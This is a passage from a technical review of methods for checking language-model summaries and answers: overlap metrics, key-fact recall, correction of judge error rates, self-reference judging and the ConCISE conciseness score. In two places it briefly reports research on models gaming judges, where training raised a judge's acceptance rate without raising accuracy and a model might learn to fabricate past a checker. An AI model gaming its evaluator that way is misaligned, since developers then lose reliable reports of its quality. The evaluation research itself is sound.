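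Song and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, had a correlation of only 0.175 with human faithfulness scores. The versions that count single words and pairs of words reached 0.32 and 0.38. Word overlap correlated somewhat better with completeness, at 0.43 to 0.48, presumably because a summary that leaves out a subject also leaves out its vocabulary.

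In the hotel study, however, the number of words that a summary shared with the full hotel description had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, close to the 0.67 of the best entailment model. This test compared each summary with its source rather than with another summary. The summaries were also very short, and fabrications often introduced new words. In one example, which the researchers planted to check that annotators were paying attention, a summary of a hotel in Dubai mentioned views across the Hudson River. Word counts can catch that sort of addition, but they are much weaker against intrinsic errors, which misuse the source's own words. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that a simple "not" can make them fail.

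A more elaborate statistical filter has the same limitation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, describe a method that looks for words that are unusually prominent in a passage and takes about 2.6 microseconds per token. It helps find unsupported names, but it cannot detect faulty reasoning expressed in the subject's normal vocabulary. They recommend it only as a first filter.

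### Measuring what is missing

An omission is harder to check because it leaves nothing in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). According to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), early methods for checking long texts concentrated on precision and neglected recall.

Measuring key-fact recall starts with a list. The pool notice contains ten facts, of which the last two are conditions:

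| Fact in the source | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The pool reopens on 4 May | Yes |
| Repairs took eight months | Yes |
| Repairs cost £900,000 | No |
| Builders replaced the roof | Yes |
| Builders replaced the boiler | No |
| The pool opens at 7 a.m. | No |
| Adults pay £5 | Yes |
| Children under 12 swim free | Yes |
| All swimmers must book ahead | No |
| Children under 12 must come with an adult | No |

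Key-fact recall is 5/10, roughly what the leading models achieved in the study by Min and colleagues. That may be acceptable for a short summary, since swimmers don't need to know about the boiler. But recall for the conditions alone is 0/2. A child who arrived alone and without a booking would be turned away, even though every claim in the summary about visiting the pool is true. Neither the precision of 5/6 nor the overall recall shows that both conditions are missing, so a checker should count separately any type of fact that later use of the summary depends on, such as a user's standing instructions to an agent.

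Once the list of key facts exists, checking a summary against it is fairly easy. Min and colleagues found that annotators agreed more closely on whether a summary contained a given key fact (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79) than on whether a sentence was faithful (0.58). Annotators saw model suggestions in both tasks, which may have raised both figures.

The main difficulty is the list. GPT-4's completeness scores correlated at 0.69 with human scores when Song and colleagues gave it key facts that people had chosen, but at only 0.57 when GPT-4 chose the facts as well. Models also differ in how finely they divide a text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted about 22 claims from the average article, while five other models extracted 14 to 16. If a summary contains ten claims that are on both lists and none of the extra ones on GPT-4o's, its recall is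 45% (10/22) with GPT-4o's list but 67% (10/15) with a typical list from the other models. Recall figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same list.

Instructions about the subject matter improve the list. Min and colleagues tailored their lists to each field by studying human-written summaries. Two specialists preferred these lists 75% of the time over lists from an earlier project that had used the same criteria for every field. But none of the categories was specifically for conditions, so a developer who needs them would have to add that category.

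### Who decides what is important

If the model that wrote the summary also lists the key facts, it may leave out the same facts for the same reason. For example, if it dropped the booking rule because it treated rules as minor details, it may leave both conditions off its list as well. The list would then have eight facts, five of them in the summary, so recall would rise from 50% to 63% and the check would not show that any condition was missing.

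*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence of how serious this risk is. In its experiments, 13 models summarised medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words. If even a very short summary could answer a question, the model must have prioritised that information in practice. The researchers also asked models to rate the importance of those questions directly. On average, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the priorities shown in the models' summaries.

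Asking a model what matters therefore doesn't simply reproduce the choices it made when summarising. Physicians, for example, rated the importance of a trial's statistical results at 5 out of 5. Models rated it at 4, but their summaries implied a score of about 2.5. GPT-4o's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with those of human experts, compared with 0.25 for the ratings implied by its summaries. Asking separately for key facts can thus recover information that the same model would leave out of a summary.

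But the blind spot remains. Averaged over all the models, direct ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with expert opinion. Using another company's model may also help less than expected, because models from different families agreed about what to keep roughly as often as models from the same family. The ratings concerned kinds of information in a whole field, such as the side effects of a treatment, so they can't show whether a model that overlooks a particular sentence once will overlook it again. There also isn't always a human standard to match, since experts agreed moderately about meetings (0.60) but hardly at all about discussion sections in astrophysics papers (0.16).

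Clinicians have written summaries of patients' hospital stays for decades, leaving a large record of what they considered important. Lin, Welch and colleagues used 5,000 of these stays to train a small model to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include. To check a new machine-written summary, their system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the notes, and a model judge checks whether the summary covers each one. The system treats any that are not covered as suspected omissions.

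They compared this with a system in which GPT-5 mini judged importance. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary from each system, for 25 patients, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the omissions found using past summaries and 33% of those found using GPT-5 mini's judgment. Both clinicians confirmed 28% and 7%, respectively. Checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a model rate every sentence.

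These results cover only the omissions that the systems flagged. To learn how many the systems missed, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. The method also needs an archive of summaries written by people who knew which facts mattered. Few developers have such an archive for a model's answers or agents' session records, so they will usually have to specify the important facts another way.

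If somebody can name the fact that must survive, there is a way to test for it without relying on a model's opinion. Karkehabadi and colleagues change that fact in the source and measure how much less probable the summary becomes. If *S* is the summary, *X* the original source and *X*′ the edited one, the change is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the summary. If an edit raises the adult price in the pool notice from £5 to £6, a summary containing "Adults pay £5" becomes much less probable and Δ is large. If the edit changes only the booking rule, Δ should be close to zero, because the summary doesn't mention booking. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission.

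The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one in each pair omitted a chosen fact. The score was the chance that the method would rate a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaging over several edits gave scores of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the language model. The best method that only looked for the fact in the summary scored 0.64.

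However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect from the result for a single edit, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it cannot identify which facts are worth testing.

### How good the checkers are

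*FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues' collection of difficult summaries, produced the most discouraging results. The 12 checkers they tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did best and GPT-3.5-Turbo worst.

How Bao and colleagues chose the summaries explains much of this. They ran five checkers on summaries by ten models and kept the articles where the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When two checkers disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so on a set made up only of their disagreements, their average accuracy would be 50% no matter how good they were in general.

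*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives a broader comparison. It also leaves out the *FaithBench* summaries whose only flaws were questionable or benign, which makes the right answers clearer. These are the balanced accuracies when each checker judged whole summaries:

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 77% | 64% | 69% | 53% |
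| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80% | 79% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 76% | 63% |

The AggreFact summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, while RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by early chat models. Outside *FaithBench*, the better checkers are right about 80% of the time. With a different prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 69% on *FaithBench*, the best result of any existing method. The table is slightly unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, because both were among the checkers used to select the difficult articles.

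Human-annotated examples helped much more than a better prompt. The same paper introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that is given other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on what was wrong with them. Adding nine annotated summaries to the prompt raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* to 84%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and cleared 176 of the 203 faithful ones. The examples mainly helped it catch more errors, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Combining the verdicts of several models did no better than using o3-mini alone.

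FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles. It is much less practical for checking a model's summary of its own answer or session, because each source text is new and nobody has annotated other summaries of it. It also often accepts true additions, passing 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. Such additions matter when a summary is used as a reference point.

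In the hotel study, one model judge marked too many errors and another too few. Schmidtová and colleagues asked models to mark the exact words that were wrong. On one set of summaries, two groups of people marked 144 and 161 errors, while GPT-4o marked 298, often with nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few errors, but the ones it marked were accurate. Changing the judge could therefore change the apparent error rate severalfold for the same summaries. Telling the models to be more lenient made them report more errors.

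Judges' accuracy still varies widely. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares model judges with manual labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. Neither is among today's strongest models, so the best current judges probably do better.

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. In the hotel study, only 24% of the paid annotators passed both attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the errors the annotators had marked found that slightly over half were not errors. Showing annotators a model's verdict can also mislead them. Min and colleagues re-examined labels from an earlier project that had done this and found that 95% of the incorrect human labels matched the model's suggestion. Human labels can be the standard for testing a checker only if the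 annotators decide before they see its output.

### Correcting the error rate

An imperfect checker can be good enough for estimating how often a model's summaries contain errors, even if it can't find every faulty summary. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend correcting the estimate with a method developed in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. The correction requires the checker's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty summaries it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound summaries it passes.

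If θ is the true share of faulty summaries, the checker correctly flags a share of sensitivity × θ and wrongly flags a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). The flagged rate is the sum of the two. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a checker flags 80% of faulty summaries (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 95% of sound ones (a specificity of 0.95). If it flags 10% of a model's summaries, the true rate of faulty summaries is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. In a batch of 1,000 summaries, about 67 would be faulty, and the checker would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 933 sound ones, so almost half of its warnings would be false alarms.

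The raw rate can also be too low. With this checker, it equals the true rate only when 20% of summaries are faulty. When fewer are faulty, false alarms outnumber missed errors and the raw rate is too high. When more are faulty, the reverse is true. Raw rates therefore understate the gap between good and bad models.

Specificity matters especially when errors are rare. FaithJudge's results on *FaithBench* correspond to a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. A checker with that specificity would flag 13% of summaries even if all of them were sound. If it flagged only 10% of a batch, the formula would give a negative error rate. FaithJudge's specificity may well be higher on ordinary summaries than on the difficult ones in *FaithBench*, but a developer would have to measure it to know.

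Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires people to label some summaries that the checker has also judged. The uncertainty in those measurements carries over to the corrected rate. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.80 came from 100 faulty summaries and the specificity of 0.95 from 100 sound ones, and the checker flagged 100 of 1,000 new summaries. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% around the estimate of 6.7%. Most of that width comes from the uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 400 sound summaries instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 3% and 10%, whereas labelling more faulty ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide which kind of summary needs more labels.

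The correction still works if the error rate changes, but not if the checker's ability to recognise errors changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a checker has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it assesses. If it is less sensitive to one model's errors, the correction will make that model look better than it is. When two models are nearly tied, even a small bias can rank the wrong one higher. For a model's own summaries, the labelled examples should therefore come from that model and from the same kind of source text.

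People can avoid the correction by checking a random sample themselves, but finding no errors in it only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of summaries were faulty, the chance that 300 sampled summaries would all be sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries checked, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no errors. This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the limit after finding none in 300 summaries rises to about 1.25%.

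## Judging whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the model's own answer

A faithful summary repeats its source's mistakes, so a judge needs a different reference to check whether an answer is correct. If nobody has written one, the judge can answer the question itself and use its own answer as the reference.

### How self-reference judging works

Lin and colleagues carry out self-reference judging in three steps. A model answers a question. The judge then answers the same question without seeing the first answer. Finally, the judge receives the question, the first answer, and its own answer labelled as a reference, and decides whether the first answer is correct.

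In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes 5 in a pie. The judge's own answer for how many are left, 17, serves as the reference. The answer under test is 11, so the judge should reject that answer. In the prompt, the judge is not told that it wrote the reference, and is asked to solve the problem again before comparing the answers.

The experiment covered 11 judges and 21 tasks, with 100 questions per task. Fourteen tasks are subjects in MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and three are sets of maths word problems. The other four use conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and an answer is correct if it picks the same reply. Three weaker models supplied the answers. For comparison, the judges also graded the same answers by step-by-step reasoning with no reference. They were lenient when they did this, and on three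 representative datasets the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge that can answer a question is also better at judging other models' answers to it. For each question they recorded whether the judge's own answer was right (*G*), whether its verdict was right (*J*), and whether the answer under test was right (*A*). A lenient judge does well on right answers whatever it knows, so they removed the influence of *A* with a partial correlation:

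*r*(*G*,*J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²) × (1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)].

Testing eleven judges on three datasets gives 33 of these correlations. Without a reference, 25 were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. When the judges had their own answers as references, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 exceeded 0.5.

A higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts are more consistently right on the questions it can answer and wrong on the ones it can't, not that it judges better overall. A judge that answered 40% of questions correctly, and gave the right verdict on exactly those questions, would have a perfect correlation but give the wrong verdict 60% of the time. A high correlation is useful because it makes a judge's accuracy predictable, so a developer can choose a judge by its score on an ordinary exam.

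On MMLU Pro, self-reference improved a judge's verdicts over ordinary judging only when the judge itself answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because the two don't match.

### A simple model of the judge's accuracy

A small calculation illustrates why the judge's accuracy matters so much. Suppose every question has one right answer, and the judge accepts an answer if it matches the reference and rejects it otherwise. The reference is right with probability *p*, and the answer under test is independently right with probability *q*. When both are wrong, they match with probability *s*.

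If the reference is right, the verdict is always right, which contributes *p*. If the reference is wrong, the judge rejects every right answer. Its verdict can then be right only if the answer under test is also wrong and differs from the reference, which contributes (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*). Therefore

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

With *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, the accuracy is 0.928 for a judge with *p* = 0.9 and 0.64 for one with *p* = 0.5. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the cases divide as follows:

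| Reference | Answer under test | Verdict | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts, correctly | 540 | 300 |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects, correctly | 360 | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects, wrongly | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Rejects, correctly | 28 | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Accepts, wrongly | 12 | 60 |

Accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 0.6, so the weaker judge gains only four percentage points by using its reference. If *p* fell below about 0.44, accepting every answer would be more accurate.

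If the reference is a faithful summary of the answer being judged, the two always agree, so the judge accepts every answer and its accuracy falls to *q*, however capable the judge is.

The correlation in the illustration is also a poor guide to accuracy. The ordinary correlation between a right reference and a right verdict is 0.84 for the stronger judge and 0.75 for the weaker one, although the weaker judge makes five times as many mistakes. The illustration can also reproduce the threshold that Lin and colleagues observed. When ordinary judging is right 64% of the time, self-reference is better only if *p* exceeds 0.5, and this threshold rises to 0.72 when ordinary judging is right 80% of the time.

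Both judges are more reliable when they accept an answer as matching the model's own than when they reject it. The stronger judge accepts 552 answers, of which 98% are right, and rejects 448, of which 87% are wrong. For the weaker judge, 83% of the accepted answers are right, but only 53% of the rejected ones are wrong.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar imbalance with references that came from datasets rather than from the judge. Of 624 verdicts based on the references, 5 wrongly accepted an answer and 66 wrongly rejected one, mostly because the references were incomplete. The simple model leaves out this problem because it allows only one right answer per question. In 26 further cases, the reference labels marked answers wrong that human annotators considered right. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3,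 while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. A sensible procedure is therefore to accept answers that match the reference and look for outside evidence on the rest.

If the judge's own answer is long, a developer might have the judge summarize it and use the summary as the reference. The summary still comes from an independent answer, so it can expose errors in the answer being judged, but any mistake in the summary lowers *p*. If summarizing makes 5% of the correct references wrong, *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.855 and the judge's accuracy falls from 0.928 to about 0.896.

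### When models make the same mistakes

The value of *s* was arbitrary, and real values can be much higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, models choosing among those options at random would agree a third of the time. The tested models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A stronger judge may therefore have a higher *s* as well as a higher *p*, which would cancel part of its advantage.

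*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Setting *s* to 0.87 in the illustration lowers the stronger judge's accuracy from 0.928 to 0.905 and the weaker judge's from 0.64 to 0.526. *s* may be lower when models write their own answers, because they have more ways to be wrong and aren't all shown the same tempting wrong option.

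Replacing the judge's answer with a majority vote isn't a reliable remedy. In the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Assuming that the reference and the answer are independent can also make self-reference look worse than it is. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so answers are less likely to be right on questions where the reference is wrong. If only 30% of answers are right on those questions, instead of 60%, the weaker judge's accuracy rises from 0.64 to 0.745 (with *s* back at 0.3), because it wrongly rejects fewer right answers.

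When a model judges its own earlier answer, *s* is likely to be especially high, because the earlier answer and the one it is compared with will both repeat any falsehood the model has learned.

### Answering before comparing

The judge's answer has to be independent of the answer under test, and telling the judge to work independently may not ensure this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without a reference. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning, to leave plenty of room for errors.

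Zhou then changed only how the judge worked. When its prompt told it to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the answer under test the whole time. Hiding that answer until the judge had written its own gave about the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

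These results fit a limit that Zhou proves. A judge that solves the problem independently of the answer it is judging, and accepts only exact matches, can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. So the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. In the simple model, that share is (1 − *p*)*s*, which is never more than 1 − *p*. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems alone, so an independent judge would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The judge that was told to recompute accepted ten times that share, so its solution must have depended on the answer it was shown.

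This may partly explain the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues found without a reference. Their ordinary prompt also told the judge to solve the question independently, but the judge could already see the answer under test. Supplying an answer that the judge had written earlier would have reduced the influence of the answer under test.

Writing its own answer first doesn't help a judge model that can't solve the problem. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far the share they accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, this overestimate fell from 38 percentage points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it rose from 59 points to 64.

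### Using one generator to grade another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument about any automatic score that works without a human-written reference. They argue that using such a score amounts to grading one text generator with another, and that researchers shouldn't measure progress this way.

1. A text generator can be described as a function θ(*x*, *y*) that scores a possible output *y* for an input *x*, together with a search for the output with the highest score.
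2. A reference-free measure *M*(*x*, *y*) also takes only the input and the output and returns a score. It can therefore serve as a generator, since some output must score highest under it.
3. The best possible system under the measure is thus the measure's own generator. Anyone can raise their score by searching for outputs it favours, without making a better system.
4. Comparing systems with the measure is roughly the same as comparing their outputs with its favourite output. Systems that resemble the underlying generator do well, and a system that writes something better loses points for the difference.

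Researchers tested two measures of translation and one of summarisation. To exploit COMET-QE, one of the translation measures, they had an existing system produce several translations and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. From German to English, the chosen translations scored 38% higher than the best competing system's. For summaries, they repeatedly added the sentence from the article that most raised the summary's score on QuestEval, a measure based on question answering. On one dataset, the resulting summaries had some of the lowest scores when compared with human-written references.

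The fourth step was to use the output each measure scored highest as a reference, and to score the competing systems by their similarity to it. These scores had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with the measures' own scores. The measures also often scored machine-written text above human-written text. In one example, a German sentence means that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for "hangover" can also mean "tomcat", and a translation saying that the man has a powerful cat scored higher than the correct one.

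The second step alone does not show that a measure is flawed. Even a perfect judge would assign a score to each question and answer, and its highest-scoring output would be the best answer. The argument therefore depends on evidence that the outputs real measures score highest are mediocre. Deutsch and colleagues provide some, but they assessed quality mainly with other automatic measures because collecting new human judgments would have cost too much. They also cite an earlier study of one of the translation measures, which found no sign that similarity to the measure's own output had distorted its rankings. They reply that the bias exists even if that study found no harm from it.

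### How far the argument reaches own summaries

The argument closely fits self-reference judging. The judge writes its reference from the question alone, so the score still depends only on the question and the answer being judged. The judge's own answer gets the highest score, and the judge marks an answer wrong if it corrects the judge's mistake. With *p* = 0.5, this happened to 300 of the 1,000 answers in the illustration.

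However, optimising against the judge does little harm if the answer it favours is usually right. When Zhou repeated the training on maths problems with the judge's independent answer as the standard, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better standard prevented the model from learning to mislead the judge, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The argument against using a judge's own answer as the reference is stronger when the judge ranks other models' summaries of a document by their similarity to its own. A maths problem has one right answer, but a document has many good summaries, so similarity to one of them mostly measures whether another model selected the same facts. A summary that includes an important condition will lose points if the judge's summary omitted it.

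A summary of the answer being tested works differently as a reference, because it changes with the answer and there is no single preferred output to search for.

Deutsch and colleagues still recommend reference-free scores for diagnosing a system's behaviour, as long as nobody treats the highest score as the goal. A summary's faithfulness depends on the source text, and a human-written summary would add no obvious benefit when checking for it. So the checks for fabrication described earlier can be useful, although a model trained to pass a particular checker might learn to fabricate in ways that the checker misses.

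### Human-written and model-written references

Where a task does need references, Deutsch and colleagues recommend paying people to write them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reference is useful because a person wrote it. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular set of test conversations. Six models each answered all 200 questions, and people graded the 1,200 answers.

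Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, each judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one, with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows their agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
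|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Giving the judge its own answer as a reference improved agreement for all five models on questions the judge had answered correctly, but for none of them on questions it had got wrong. Most of the declines on the latter questions are small enough to be chance, but the gap between the judge's own references and human references is far too large to be. Results were less consistent when judges graded one answer at a time, though human references still gave the highest agreement for every judge.

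These models are now old, and newer ones could answer more of the questions. But the experiment supports the simple model's main prediction, that a judge's own answer is useful only on questions the judge already gets right. In practice, a developer without reference answers doesn't know which questions those are.

The reference's correctness appears to matter more than who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave its answers to all five judges as references. Overall agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. When people edited the human-written references to be plausible but wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, much lower than with no reference. Giving judges their own answers as references also increases their bias towards those answers.

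Model-written references can contain many errors, even in well-known tests. MT-Bench supplied GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. They recommend that people at least verify every reference, which should take less work than writing every reference themselves.

### When the judge disregards its reference

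Verifying references helps only if the judge follows them. *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question, the researchers prepared one answer that matched the correct reference and another that matched the false one. The judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference supplied, so it should have accepted an answer that repeated a false reference.

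One study tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. On science questions, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time with the original references but only 49.8% when each was replaced with a random term of the same type. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. The judges' most common failure was to reject answers that matched the false reference. With more plausible false references, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1%.

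The researchers attribute these failures to the judges relying on their own knowledge. Judges disregarded references more often when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and less often when the question concerned facts that change quickly. When the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, but some reasoning models were. With random references on the science questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The accuracy of the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its drop in accuracy with plausible false references but increased the drop with random ones from 49 to 66 percentage points. A firmer instruction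 to use the reference reduced both drops but didn't eliminate either.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges made good use of human references on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. The references in that experiment were true and included a worked solution, which may have made them easier to accept than a bare, sometimes absurd name. Many of the questions were also calculations, on which a model may have no firm prior answer. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a false reference, against their instructions, and grade the answer correctly.

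When a judge model uses its own answer as the reference, the reference matches what the model has learned, so the model is unlikely to overrule it. If the model has wrongly learned that water boils at 86 °C on the summit of Mount Everest, its reference will contain the same error, and it will mark the correct temperature wrong. A human-written reference could correct the mistake, but the model is most likely to disregard references that contradict what it has learned.

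## Judging length and padding against the model's own shorter version

A model's summary of its own answer may help measure how much of the answer is padding, though it can't show whether the answer is correct. If the model can shorten the answer without losing anything the reader needs, the words it removed were unnecessary. ConCISE, the measure of wordiness mentioned at the start, uses this idea to score answers.

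### How ConCISE works

Ghafari and colleagues, who work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, call an answer concise if nobody could remove a word without harming its meaning or accuracy. To estimate how far an answer falls short of that ideal, they give a model the question and the answer and ask for all three shorter versions in one reply. The score is the average length of these versions as a share of the answer's length. If the answer has *A* words, and the paraphrased summary, the selected sentences and the pruned copy have *a*, *e* and *p* words, then

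ConCISE = (*a*/*A* + *e*/*A* + *p*/*A*) ÷ 3.

Suppose a model shortens a 100-word answer to 40, 50 and 60 words. The score is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.5. An answer that the model can't shorten scores 1, and a lower score means more padding.

The published definition contradicts itself. The printed formula simplifies to the one above only if its symbols are the lengths of the shortened versions, but Ghafari and colleagues define them as the differences in length between the answer and each version. That would reverse the scale, so an answer that the model could shorten only to 80, 90 and 100 words would score 0.1 instead of 0.9. Since the reported scores rise with human ratings of conciseness, the symbols must be lengths. Ghafari and colleagues also set a value to zero when the "shortened" version is longer than the answer. This makes sense for differences, but with lengths it would give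 some of the most concise answers the worst possible score, so capping each ratio at 1 would be better.

### A test with deliberate padding

The test used answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a notably longer version of each answer by repeating and rephrasing its content and adding filler. It was instructed to keep every fact and add no new ones. Three people then rated answers for conciseness on a five-point scale and, in a separate set of pairs, chose the more concise answer. For comparison, Ghafari and colleagues also asked a GPT model directly to score conciseness or choose between two answers.

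| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.628 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.537 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.518 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.473 | 94% |
| Asking a model directly | −0.108 | 39% |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation of −0.108 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 39% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Having a model shorten the answers and then counting words worked clearly better than asking the model for its opinion.

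But the results omit the most obvious comparison, a plain word count. Because GPT-4o wrote the padded answers to be longer, always picking the shorter answer might have agreed with the human raters just as often. The test therefore can't show that the shortened versions add anything beyond the original's word count.

Deliberate padding is also the easiest kind to remove, because it consists of repetition and filler. Ordinary answers are often padded differently. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to legal questions with expert answers that average 536 words. Most models wrote far more, largely because they added section headings, background, citations and step-by-step analysis of undisputed points. A model shortening such an answer has to decide which explanations the reader can do without, a decision the Wikipedia test did not require.

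The legal answers also show why length alone is a poor guide to quality. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.7), apparently because the more capable models wrote more. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with the second-highest accuracy but some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. A developer who chose the model with the shortest answers could easily end up with a less capable one.

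### When the shorter version drops a condition

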